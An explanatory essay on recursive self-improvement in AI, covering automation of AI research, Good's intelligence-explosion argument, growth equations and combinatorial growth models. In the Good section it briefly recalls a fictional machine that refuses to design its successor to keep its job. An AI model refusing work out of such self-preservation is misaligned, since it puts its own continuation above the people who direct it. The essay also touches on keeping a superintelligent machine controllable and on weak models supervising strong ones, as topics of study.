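# Hyper-exponential growth from AI that improves the making of AI

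## What does it mean for AI to improve the process that makes AI?

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of producing new and more capable AI systems. People did all of it for most of the field's history, but since about 2023 the leading AI companies have given a growing share to their own systems, so each generation of AI helps to build the next. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes this pattern, which is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. It is a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, and the research yields more capable AI. Some people who study the loop expect it to keep speeding up progress, perhaps explosively. Others expect a one-time boost, or think that shortages of computing power and good ideas will slow the loop down.

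### How developers make a model

AI R&D produces models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the system turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training program sets the weights automatically by running an enormous number of examples through the model and adjusting them slightly each time to improve the results.

Work on a new model starts with ideas, such as a different internal layout or a cheaper training method. Researchers turn an idea into code and try it on small models first, because a full-sized attempt uses a great deal of compute (computing power). Other staff collect data, mostly text and program code, and clean it, which is much harder than scraping websites, as the online primer *Understanding AI* explains. The model then learns to predict this data in a large training run, which takes about three months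 for a leading model, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). Developers then make the model useful through further training, which takes much less time. For instance, they have it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed. They also test the model for ability and for dangerous behaviour, and use what they learn to come up with the next round of ideas.

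AI systems now contribute to nearly all of this work, but much more to some parts than to others. They have gone furthest in coding. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, credits Claude with most of the company's new code. Claude also helps keep training systems running. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, when the work would normally take two or three days.

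Claude can match or outperform a skilled human at carrying out a well-specified experiment, according to Anthropic. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who said that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments and AI systems running them and correcting much of the work. Models can also produce and grade training data, as they do in several research systems listed in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026). Anthropic also has an automated Claude reviewer check proposed changes to its code for bugs and security flaws before they are merged.

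People still matter most in choosing what to do. As of November 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* came out, AI systems proposed and tested their own ideas in some projects, but people set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. In one such project, in April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

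### Growth rates and doubling times

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, where Davidson and colleagues work, gives an example of growth with feedback. Each year, 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of that output, 2 units, goes back in as new input. The input's growth rate is therefore 2 in 200, or 1% a year, and at that rate it takes about 70 years to double. If doubling the input exactly doubles the output, 400 units produce 40, of which 4 go back in, and the growth rate is still 1%. The next doubling also takes about 70 years, although it adds twice as much input. Growth with a constant doubling time is called exponential growth.

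So a system can feed on its own output indefinitely without accelerating. It accelerates if doubling the number of units more than doubles their output. If 400 units produce 80 instead of 40, and 800 units produce 320, the growth rate rises from 1% to 2% to 4%, and the doubling time falls from 70 years to 35 years to a little under 18.

Hyper-exponential growth, which many papers call super-exponential, is growth that eventually overtakes every exponential. This requires a growth rate that rises without limit. If the rate rises from 1% to 4% and stays there, the result is just a steeper exponential.

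### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already wrote of putting a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, at which point an "explosion" would occur. The version that everyone quotes comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In steps:

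1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

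In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers reconstructs the reasoning missing from step 3. If people built the ultraintelligent machine, then it is within the range of what people can design. A better designer can go beyond that range, so the machine can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the next machine, as long as more intelligence always brings more skill at design and there are better designs left to find.

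A machine that could do this might not do it. Good recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers sets aside such refusals, along with disasters and deliberate prevention, as "defeaters".

The serious gap is between steps 3 and 4. Good offered no argument about how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each would take to design. Chalmers calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This might be false. Suppose a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, which yields only 2.5% in the one after, and so on. Every machine in this endless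 series designs a better one, as step 3 requires, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

The growth rate depends on both the size of the gains and the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from an AI system to the successor it helps build. If each system is 10% better than its designer and takes a year to produce, capability grows by 10% a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the gains stay at 10% but each system takes longer to produce than the one before, growth is slower than exponential. The growth rate rises only if the gains get bigger or the generation time shrinks.

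In 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky added a premise about time to the argument, in a passage that Chalmers quotes. In his example, computing speed doubles for every two years of work by the designers, who are AI systems running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. These intervals add up to four years, by which time the model has gone through infinitely many doublings. This is singular growth, the extreme case of hyper-exponential growth, in which a mathematical model reaches infinity at a finite date. Chalmers points out that physics rules out the infinity, and Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the estimate. The example is still useful because it makes explicit the assumption that every doubling requires the same amount of thinking and nothing else. Neither part of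 that assumption is obviously true of AI research. Chalmers also treats an explosion of speed and an explosion of intelligence as logically independent, so an argument for one does not by itself establish the other.

It also matters which quantity is growing. *Against the singularity hypothesis* separates the choice of quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that the acceleration will bring a break in human history. Chalmers concedes that if Good's argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. One way to avoid this problem is to track a particular ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, instead of general intelligence. Another is to measure algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to reach a given level of capability, as much of the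 recent empirical work does.

### Better software, better chips, more chips

Good wrote only of machines designing machines. Davidson and colleagues split the process into three feedback loops, according to what the AI improves. The Anthropic and OpenAI examples above all belong to the software loop, in which AI improves training algorithms, data, the further training after the large run, and how a finished model uses compute. In the complete form of this loop, AI would do all the research and engineering at a leading AI company. The main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new model.

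In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at semiconductor firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Better chips supply more compute, which lets a company train more capable models and run more copies of its AI researchers at once. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but making as many of the new chips as there are old ones would take very roughly twelve months. Davidson and colleagues base this estimate on how fast Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has been doubling.

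The chip production loop would increase the number of chips. Robots and AI systems would mine the raw materials and build and run the factories. The extra chips would be used to train better AI, which would design better robots. This loop is the slowest because a new chip factory takes years to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first and chip production last. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can use their own workflows as training data. Much of the knowledge behind chip design passes from master to apprentice at other firms, and hardware experiments must be done physically. Chip production needs advanced robotics, where progress has been relatively slow. This forecast could be wrong in detail, and Davidson and colleagues call the choice of exactly three loops "somewhat arbitrary". The loops can operate together, so a software loop too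 weak to sustain acceleration by itself might do so when combined with better chips or more of them. Such an acceleration would probably be less sudden, because the added loops have longer delays.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to a 2007 chapter by Yudkowsky, who used it to describe what a "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and modify itself, would do. People have since used the term in different senses. Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed in July 2026 that everyone who uses it means some feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. People disagree about how much feedback the term implies.

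Some people count any feedback from AI into AI development as recursive self-improvement (RSI). The METR researchers put Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in this group, and by that definition RSI is already happening. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth hyper-exponential. Zhang and colleagues make a related distinction, which they take from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. "Weak" RSI improves a system's performance within a fixed method, while "strong" RSI improves the ability to improve. They write that no deployed system has convincingly achieved strong RSI.

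Some definitions of RSI require full autonomy. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's piece, define it as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor by itself, and say "we are not there yet". Scribner's definition, an AI model building better versions of itself without human guidance, amounts to the same thing. Cunningham records that Clark has elsewhere allowed for both a "maximalist" version, in which AI builds its successor autonomously, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up and the speed-ups compound.

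The confusion over what RSI means has reached politics. *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026), an AIAIAI.FYI article relaying a Reuters story, reports that on 30 November 2026 the British prime minister cited a finding by the AI Security Institute that RSI had sped up sharply in recent months. The institute's primer, dated the same day, explains RSI as the full automation of AI R&D. Full automation had not begun, so it could not have sped up. Burnham's remark makes sense only if RSI means feedback in general.

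Autonomy and acceleration can each occur without the other. A fully autonomous system might design successors whose gains shrink in the 10%, 5%, 2.5% pattern, and so make very little progress. A company whose staff still chose every project might see its growth rate rise year after year. For this reason the METR researchers, in a paper with seven other economists, stopped using RSI as a technical term. They ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning a growth rate that keeps rising while outside inputs such as staff and compute stay fixed. It may be possible to answer that question with data, and the answer does not depend on whether a human still approves the work.

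World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* raises the prospect that abundant machine intelligence would also speed up other technology and the production of goods and services. More generally, growth itself may speed up if machines take over from people the work of combining ideas, goods and institutions into new ones, and then do the same with the results.

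## When does repeated self-application outgrow every exponential?

Repeating an operation on its own result can produce steady growth or growth far faster than any exponential, depending on the operation. Repeated addition gives multiplication, so five twos added together make 2 × 5, or 10. Repeated multiplication gives powers, so five twos multiplied together make 2^5, or 32. Repeated powers give tetration, which stacks the twos in a tower, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of three twos is 2^(2^2), or 16. A tower of four is 2^16, or 65,536. A tower of five is a number with almost twenty thousand digits, according to the blog post *Tetration* (2023).

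The same differences appear when a fixed rule turns each value of a growing quantity into the next. Here every rule starts at 2:

| Rule for the next value | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Double it | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Square it | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| Raise 2 to that power | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 | almost 20,000 digits |

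Adding 2 gives linear growth and doubling gives exponential growth. Squaring gives double-exponential growth, which falls between the exponential and the towers. Starting from 2, the value after n steps is 2^(2^n), so the exponent grows exponentially. Doubling describes a series of AI systems that each improve on their predecessor by the same factor. With squaring, doubling the designer's capability also doubles the factor by which its successor improves on it. That factor eventually exceeds any fixed one, so squaring outgrows every exponential if every step takes the same time.

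None of these rules ever reaches infinity, because each step turns one finite number into another. But some models of AI research reach infinity within a few years because they treat time differently.

### Continuous feedback

Most of these models treat improvement as continuous. Let A stand for a system's capability, or for its algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt for the speed at which A rises. The standard equation is

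dA/dt = kA^p

where k sets the overall pace and p, the growth exponent, sets the strength of the feedback. Economists calculate p from such things as how fast ideas get harder to find, but for now it can be any number. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1). As A rises, the growth rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p is exactly 1, and climbs without limit if p is above 1.

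To solve the equation, gather everything that involves A on one side, which gives A^(−p) dA = k dt, and integrate from the starting level A₀ at time zero. For every p except 1, the result is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

and for p = 1 it is the exponential A₀e^(kt). Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, so that growth begins at 10% a year whatever the value of p:

| p | A after t years | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
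|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0.1t (linear) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| ½ | (1 + 0.05t)² (quadratic) | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) (exponential) | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) (hyperbolic) | 2 | 10 | infinite |

With p = 2, A takes 5 years to double, then 2.5, then 1.25, and all these intervals add up to 10 years. In this family of equations, all hyper-exponential growth (p above 1) reaches infinity at a finite date, t* = 1/((p−1)kA₀^(p−1)). The roboticist Hans Moravec, who solved a version of the equation in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), had not expected an exponent as low as 2 to be enough. In the example above, lowering p to 1.1 delays the date to year 100, and lowering it to 1.01 delays it to year 1,000.

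### Between exponential and singular growth

That conclusion depends on choosing a power of A. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, examines the more general rule dA/dt = f(A) in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). The function f can be any that stays positive, so A always keeps growing. Growth is hyper-exponential if the growth rate, f(A)/A, rises without limit as A rises.

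Reaching infinity at a finite date takes more than that. Time is distance divided by speed, so a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times all the way from A₀ to infinity gives the date:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral converges, the total is finite and growth is singular. If the total is infinite, A still eventually passes every level, but there is no date by which it has passed them all. When f(A) = kA^p, the integral converges exactly when p > 1, which agrees with the solution above.

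The function f(A) = kA log A, using the natural logarithm, gives growth that is hyper-exponential but not singular. Its growth rate is k log A, which rises without limit as A grows. If L = log A, then dL/dt is the speed of A divided by A, which is k log A, or kL. L therefore grows exponentially, and A, which is e^L, grows double-exponentially. If L doubles every decade, A is squared every decade, going from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million in thirty years. The integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which increases slowly but without limit, so A does not reach infinity in finite time.

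Raising the logarithm in A log A to the power 1.01 is enough to make the growth singular, so that A reaches infinity in finite time. Multiplying by another logarithm instead, to get A log A log(log A), gives triple-exponential growth, which remains finite at any finite time. Moravec found the same pattern and kept adding logarithms, wondering about a function that would be "only infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity".

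The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil thinks that growth does follow A log A. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he claimed that technology shows "double" exponential growth. A later book appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), explains the logarithm by a network effect. If each of n users benefits in proportion to log n, the value of the whole network is proportional to n log n. The appendix also reports that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of the century and every year by 2005. Kurzweil objects to singular growth on the grounds that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy seem finite.

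Neither argument gives much reason to favour A log A. Doubling times also shrink when p is 2, so three of them are not enough to distinguish the two curves. Finite resources also rule out double-exponential growth, only later. A quantity that starts at 10 and is squared every decade passes the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10^80, within 70 years. Ord gives a better reason to take A log A seriously. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the others' findings spread, in proportion to log A, then their combined output is proportional to A log A. But Ord concedes that any duplication of effort, or any shortage of easy ideas, could move growth outside this narrow range.

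### Growth in steps

In a continuous equation, an improvement speeds up research the instant it occurs. In practice, the improvement has to be built into a working system before it can speed up anything. Ord compares this delay with the one in audio feedback, when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are short enough for a smooth curve to describe the result well enough, but one cycle of AI research can take months or years.

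If every generation takes one year, only a finite number of generations have finished by any given date. Each has added a finite gain, however large, so A is finite. Under the continuous rule dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity in finite time, but if each generation adds A² to A, growth is only double-exponential. Adding e^A each time produces towers of exponentials, like the last row of the first table, and these are also finite.

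The same is true if generations keep getting shorter but never fall below some minimum, such as a day, because growth is then no faster than it would be with one-day generations from the start. The staircase shape doesn't matter either. Ord also considers a smooth model with a fixed delay, in which the speed of improvement depends on the value of A a year earlier. Each year's growth then depends only on the finite values of the year before, so A stays finite.

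Doubling time and generation time are easy to confuse. In the squaring example, with one generation a year, A goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. It doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so its average doubling time falls from a year to six months, three months and six weeks, and keeps falling towards zero. Growth is hyper-exponential, but A never reaches infinity because the generation time stays at one year.

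Ord proves that growth in steps is singular if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains add up without limit, so that A eventually passes every level.

Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, A never exceeds a fixed ceiling. The two conditions are also sufficient together, because infinitely many generations then finish within a finite time, and their combined gains raise A past every level.

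Singular growth therefore depends mainly on shortening the generations. The gains can stay constant or even shrink, as long as they do not shrink too quickly, but even very large gains cannot make up for a generation time that stays too long. Ord concludes that if AI research does outgrow every exponential, we should normally expect growth without a singularity, which looked like a curiosity in the continuous models.

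### Faster machines that design faster machines

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a loop that would meet both conditions. In Ord's simplified version, which has the same figures as Yudkowsky's later example, successive doublings of computing speed take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on. The first n doublings take 4 − 4/2^n years in total. After ten doublings, less than two days of the four years remain for the infinitely many doublings still to come.

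The model in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is continuous and includes money. Solomonoff assumed that human scientists alone halve the cost of computing every four years, and that the halving time drops to two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. After that, the research community grows at a speed equal to annual spending times the computing power a dollar buys, and a larger community lowers the cost of computing faster.

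How soon the model reaches infinity depends on spending. If a year's budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human computer science community at the starting price, the model reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down, but he still expected growth by a factor of at least 100 in the 11-year case.

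Growth can reach infinity in a finite time even if speed does not double with each generation of machines. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) expected singular growth to require a stronger assumption than it does. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential, but if it rises with the square of knowledge, growth reaches infinity in a finite time. A similar border appears when we add up the time taken by successive generations. Suppose the first generation takes two years and the nth is n² times as fast as the first. The generations then take 2 years, ½, 2/9, ⅛ and so on, which adds up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, they take 2 years, 1, ⅔, ½ and so on, and the total grows without limit, although a million generations would fit into 29 years. The exact threshold for a finite total lies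 just above n log n log(log n), and so on through further logarithms, much as it did for f(A).

Singular growth can also be slow for a very long time. Ord contrasts two loops. I assume that the first generation lasts a year in both.

In one loop, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits, all in just over two years. A never becomes infinite in finite time, because the generation times, 1 + ½ + ⅓ and so on, have no finite total. In the other loop, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. A reaches infinity after about 100.6 years, but by year 99 it has risen by only about 415. Anyone living through the first two years would have far more to fear from the loop that never reaches infinity. Ord likewise warns that a tenfold speed-up, even without changing the shape of the curve,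 would pack a decade of progress into every year.

### What ends the growth

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops in AI development take decades, such as inventing a new way to print chips. Others take months, such as designing a better training method. The fastest take seconds, such as a model rewriting its scaffold, the program that supplies it with tools and instructions. But the scaffold accounts for only a small part of an AI system's research ability, so Ord expects rewriting it to stop helping soon if the model itself stays the same. The minimum generation time in real laboratories depends on compute, data and how long experiments take.

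A minimum generation time would eventually turn singular growth into exponential growth. Suppose that each generation is 50% better than the last and that people working alone need a year to produce one. Capability then grows exponentially, by 50% a year. Once AI begins to do the research, each generation takes 10% less time than the one before. With no minimum, the generation times would add up to ten years, at which point A would be infinite. With a minimum of one month, the acceleration stops after 24 generations, a little over nine years in, when A is about 17,000 times its starting level. Growth is exponential again from then on, but at about 130-fold a year.

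These are the first three phases of the explosion that Ord finds plausible: an exponential at human speed, a hyper-exponential period while generations get shorter, and a much steeper exponential at machine speed. The third phase is exponential only if each generation still improves A by the same proportion. If each generation added only a fixed amount to A, growth would eventually become linear.

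In the last phase, A approaches a ceiling. The simplest equation for this is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. The second term reduces the growth rate by 1% when A is a hundredth of K, by half when A is half of K, and to zero at K, so the curve flattens into an S. A model that ignores the ceiling can therefore be accurate for most of the climb but badly wrong about the end.

The ceiling might be well below perfect intelligence. Even the best possible silicon chip or neural network could fall far short of what physics allows. Training data might lack whole areas of knowledge that people rarely put into words. A system might become too large or complicated to keep improving. Even a perfect reasoner would still need experiments and could not predict every chaotic system. The power-law models leave out all of these limits, and in them weak feedback slows A's growth but never stops it.

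In an interview recorded in July (Wiblin 2026), Ord said that recursive self-improvement would probably not set off an intelligence explosion.

### The choice of measure

Whether growth counts as hyper-exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord sees no agreement on which scale is natural for chess or for intelligence in general.

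If A goes to infinity at some date, so does log A, and the reverse is also true. Researchers can therefore look for this singular growth in either a measure or its logarithm, although the choice can matter when they look for hyper-exponential growth.

Other changes of scale can make an infinity vanish. Suppose a system fails at 10% of its tasks, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a year. In year 10 the rate reaches zero and the system is 100% reliable, which is impressive but not paradoxical. The same system can also be measured by the average number of tasks it attempts per failure. That number is 10 at the start, 20 in year 5 and 100 in year 9, and it becomes infinite in year 10. It is exactly ten times the hyperbolic curve in the table for p = 2. Ord compares this with the edge of a black hole, where an infinity in the equations turned out to come from the coordinates physicists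 had used.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, behaves somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests, at any length. A system with that reliability might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute. A longer time horizon also wouldn't necessarily shorten the generation time, because it measures how long a system can keep going, not how fast it works.

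Algorithmic efficiency has a related weakness. Extreme efficiency would in effect supply unlimited AI labour, but Ord doubts that this labour would be skilled at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and performance might level off on problems without such a check. But a model of efficiency alone may also underestimate what the loop can do, because it leaves out any gains from making the AI more intelligent.

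### Why early data cannot settle the question

Suppose that capability, A, grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and that the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points every month. A then grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. This outgrows every exponential but is finite at every date. In the power-law model, by contrast, a growth rate that keeps rising is a sign that A will become infinite at a finite date.

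Small measurement errors matter just as much. In the earlier example, with growth starting at 10% a year, A after ten years is 2.70 if p is 0.99, 2.72 if p is 1 and 2.73 if p is 1.01. No existing test of AI capability is precise enough to distinguish these values. But by year 1,000, A is about 10^30 if p is 0.99, about 10^43 if p is 1 and infinite if p is 1.01.

Better measurements would not fully settle whether growth will be singular, because the answer depends on f(A) all the way to infinity, and researchers can observe f only at the levels AI has already reached. If f rises as A² up to the present level and in proportion to A after that, growth will settle into an exponential. If the order is reversed, growth will be singular. The equation dA/dt = kA^p avoids this difficulty only by assuming that the elasticity of research speed with respect to capability is p at every level, so that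 one good measurement would be enough.

Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. It would also help to know whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and how fast and how far generation times can shrink. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for the large training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

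## Why might machines that combine ideas make growth speed up?

The growth equations take the strength of the feedback as given and do not explain where it would come from. One explanation is that new ideas are mostly combinations of old ones, so every new idea is an ingredient for later ones. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. According to patent research that Jones cites, the share of US patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from half in the 1800s to more than three quarters in recent decades.

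*The Variance Paradox* (2025) extends this definition of innovation from science and technology to culture. Laws and customs seem to fit it too. A constitutional monarchy combines a hereditary monarch with an elected parliament, and the Japanese custom of eating fried chicken at Christmas combines an imported festival with an American restaurant chain.

The number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of ideas. N ideas make N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If a combination can be any size, each idea is either in it or out of it, which gives 2^N subsets, counting single ideas and the empty set:

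| Ideas | Pairs | Subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion |

Doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, but it squares the number of subsets. So if the stock of ideas grows exponentially, the number of pairs also grows exponentially, at twice the rate, while the number of subsets grows double-exponentially.

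Growth is faster still if every combination becomes an ingredient in turn. In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) start with two objects and add all their possible combinations at each step. The total goes from 2 to 3, 7, 127 and then about 10^38, because each total is about 2 raised to the power of the one before. Most real combinations fail, so they also tried a version in which each extra ingredient makes success a hundred times less likely. The total then stays almost flat for a long time and explodes after 144 steps instead of five. In another version, the total grows exponentially for a long time, with no sign of the explosion that follows. These totals are always finite because they grow in steps. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives a continuous version that reaches infinity at a finite date.

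In all these versions, a given combination is equally likely to succeed however many there are, and people's time doesn't limit how many can be tried. Cortês and colleagues suggest that later work could study a limit on the number of inventors. An economist had built a growth model around such a limit more than twenty years earlier.

### Weitzman's limit

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compared research to an agricultural station crossing existing plant varieties to get better ones. Two existing ideas, with enough research and some luck, yield a third. Weitzman's example, retold in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, was Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials for a light bulb filament before finding one that worked.

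Suppose an economy has 20 ideas, and one in ten pairs of ideas yields a new one. The 190 possible pairs yield 19 new ideas, for a total of 39. Those 39 ideas make 741 pairs, 551 of them untried, which yield another 55 ideas, for a total of 94. The next two rounds bring the total to 457 and then about 10,400. The total roughly doubles in the first round but grows 23-fold in the fourth. As long as one pair in ten works, this multiplier keeps rising, so the number of ideas eventually outgrows any exponential.

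The number of trials grows faster than the number of ideas. The first round takes 190 trials and the fourth nearly 100,000, about 525 times as many, but the economy enters the fourth round with only 23 times as many ideas as it had at the start. If output is proportional to the number of ideas, and every trial costs the same, no fixed share of output can pay for all the trials. Once the money runs short, the research budget determines how many pairings people can try. Doubling the number of ideas then doubles output, the budget and the number of new ideas, so growth is exponential. Weitzman, who also assumed that a fixed share of output goes to research, concluded that the capacity to turn ideas into something usable ultimately limits growth more than the supply of possible ideas does.

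Machines could supply some of that capacity. The number of trained people limits how many trials human researchers can run, whatever their budget, whereas a company can start more copies of an AI researcher whenever it can pay for the compute. But if AI makes trials a hundred times cheaper and the cost then stays constant, growth in this model is faster but still exponential. The growth rate keeps rising only if the cost of a successful trial keeps falling as ideas accumulate.

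The standard equation, dA/dt = kA^p, makes this precise if A now stands for the stock of ideas. Suppose that each 1% increase in A lowers the cost of a trial by x%, because some of the new ideas improve the machines or the way they search, but also lowers the success rate by y%, because researchers have already taken the easiest combinations. Then dA/dt is proportional to A^(1 + x − y), so p is 1 + x − y. A one-off reduction in cost raises k but does not change p. Growth becomes hyper-exponential only if x is greater than y, which means that the cost of a trial must fall faster than the success rate as ideas accumulate.

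### When good combinations are rare

The example above treats all successes as equally valuable, but most combinations are useless and a few are worth a great deal. When the economist Paul Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar, George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of the combinations weren't like "chicken ice cream". Jones builds a model on this objection, in which each combination is a recipe whose productivity is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and the economy uses the best recipe found so far. Growth then depends on how fast the best of K draws improves as K rises.

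Suppose that the share of recipes better than x is e^(−x), so that each extra point of quality makes a recipe about 2.7 times rarer. Among K recipes, about Ke^(−x) are then better than x. The best one lies roughly where that number falls to one:

Ke^(−x) = 1, so x = log K

The best of a thousand recipes scores about 6.9, the best of a million about 13.8 and the best of a billion about 20.7, so each thousandfold increase in the number of recipes searched adds about 6.9 points.

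If researchers evaluate every recipe that N ingredients can make, K is 2^N, and its logarithm is about 0.69N. Going from 20 ingredients to 40 multiplies the number of recipes by about a million but only doubles the productivity of the best one, from 13.9 to 27.7. The logarithm exactly offsets the exponential growth in recipes, so if N grows by 2% a year, productivity does too.

The result depends on how quickly good recipes thin out towards the top of the distribution. Jones works through several cases, which run here from the scarcest good recipes to the most plentiful:

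| Distribution of quality | Best of K recipes grows like | Productivity if N grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | log(log K) | linear |
| Normal (bell curve) | √(log K) | exponential, at half the rate of N |
| Exponential | log K | exponential, at the rate of N |
| Lognormal | e^√(log K) | double-exponential |
| Pareto | a power of K | double-exponential |

Combinatorial search can produce anything from linear to hyper-exponential growth. None of these cases has a singularity, because N is finite at every date.

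Jones uses patents to test which distribution is realistic. In an older model by the economist Samuel Kortum, quality follows a Pareto distribution, new ideas are large improvements, and a constant number of them each year is enough for exponential growth. If good recipes are rarer, as in the normal or exponential case, each improvement is small and the economy needs more of them every year. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model predicts. By 2019 the number had reached 186,000, or 390,000 with foreign inventors included. In Kortum's model that rise would have made the economy grow about eight times as fast, which did not happen. Patent law changed in the meantime, so the counts are hard to compare, but a separate measure of breakthrough patents also rose more than twentyfold over the century. This is reasonable evidence against the Pareto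 case for the economy as a whole, but weak evidence about AI research, where good recipes could be rarer or more common.

Jones also relies on people for the growth of N, which is exponential in the model because the number of researchers grows exponentially. The equation is dN/dt = αR^λN^φ, where R is the number of researchers and α sets the pace. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. φ is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier and negative if they use up the easy ones.

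Jones does not include machine researchers in this equation, but they are easy to add. If the human population is fixed and the machines are paid for out of output, so that R is proportional to output, then dN/dt is proportional to N^(λ + φ), because output is proportional to N in the exponential case. Growth is hyper-exponential if λ + φ is above 1. Jones's result therefore allows for acceleration, but it would come from a research workforce that grows with its own results rather than from the number of combinations.

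### AI as a search tool

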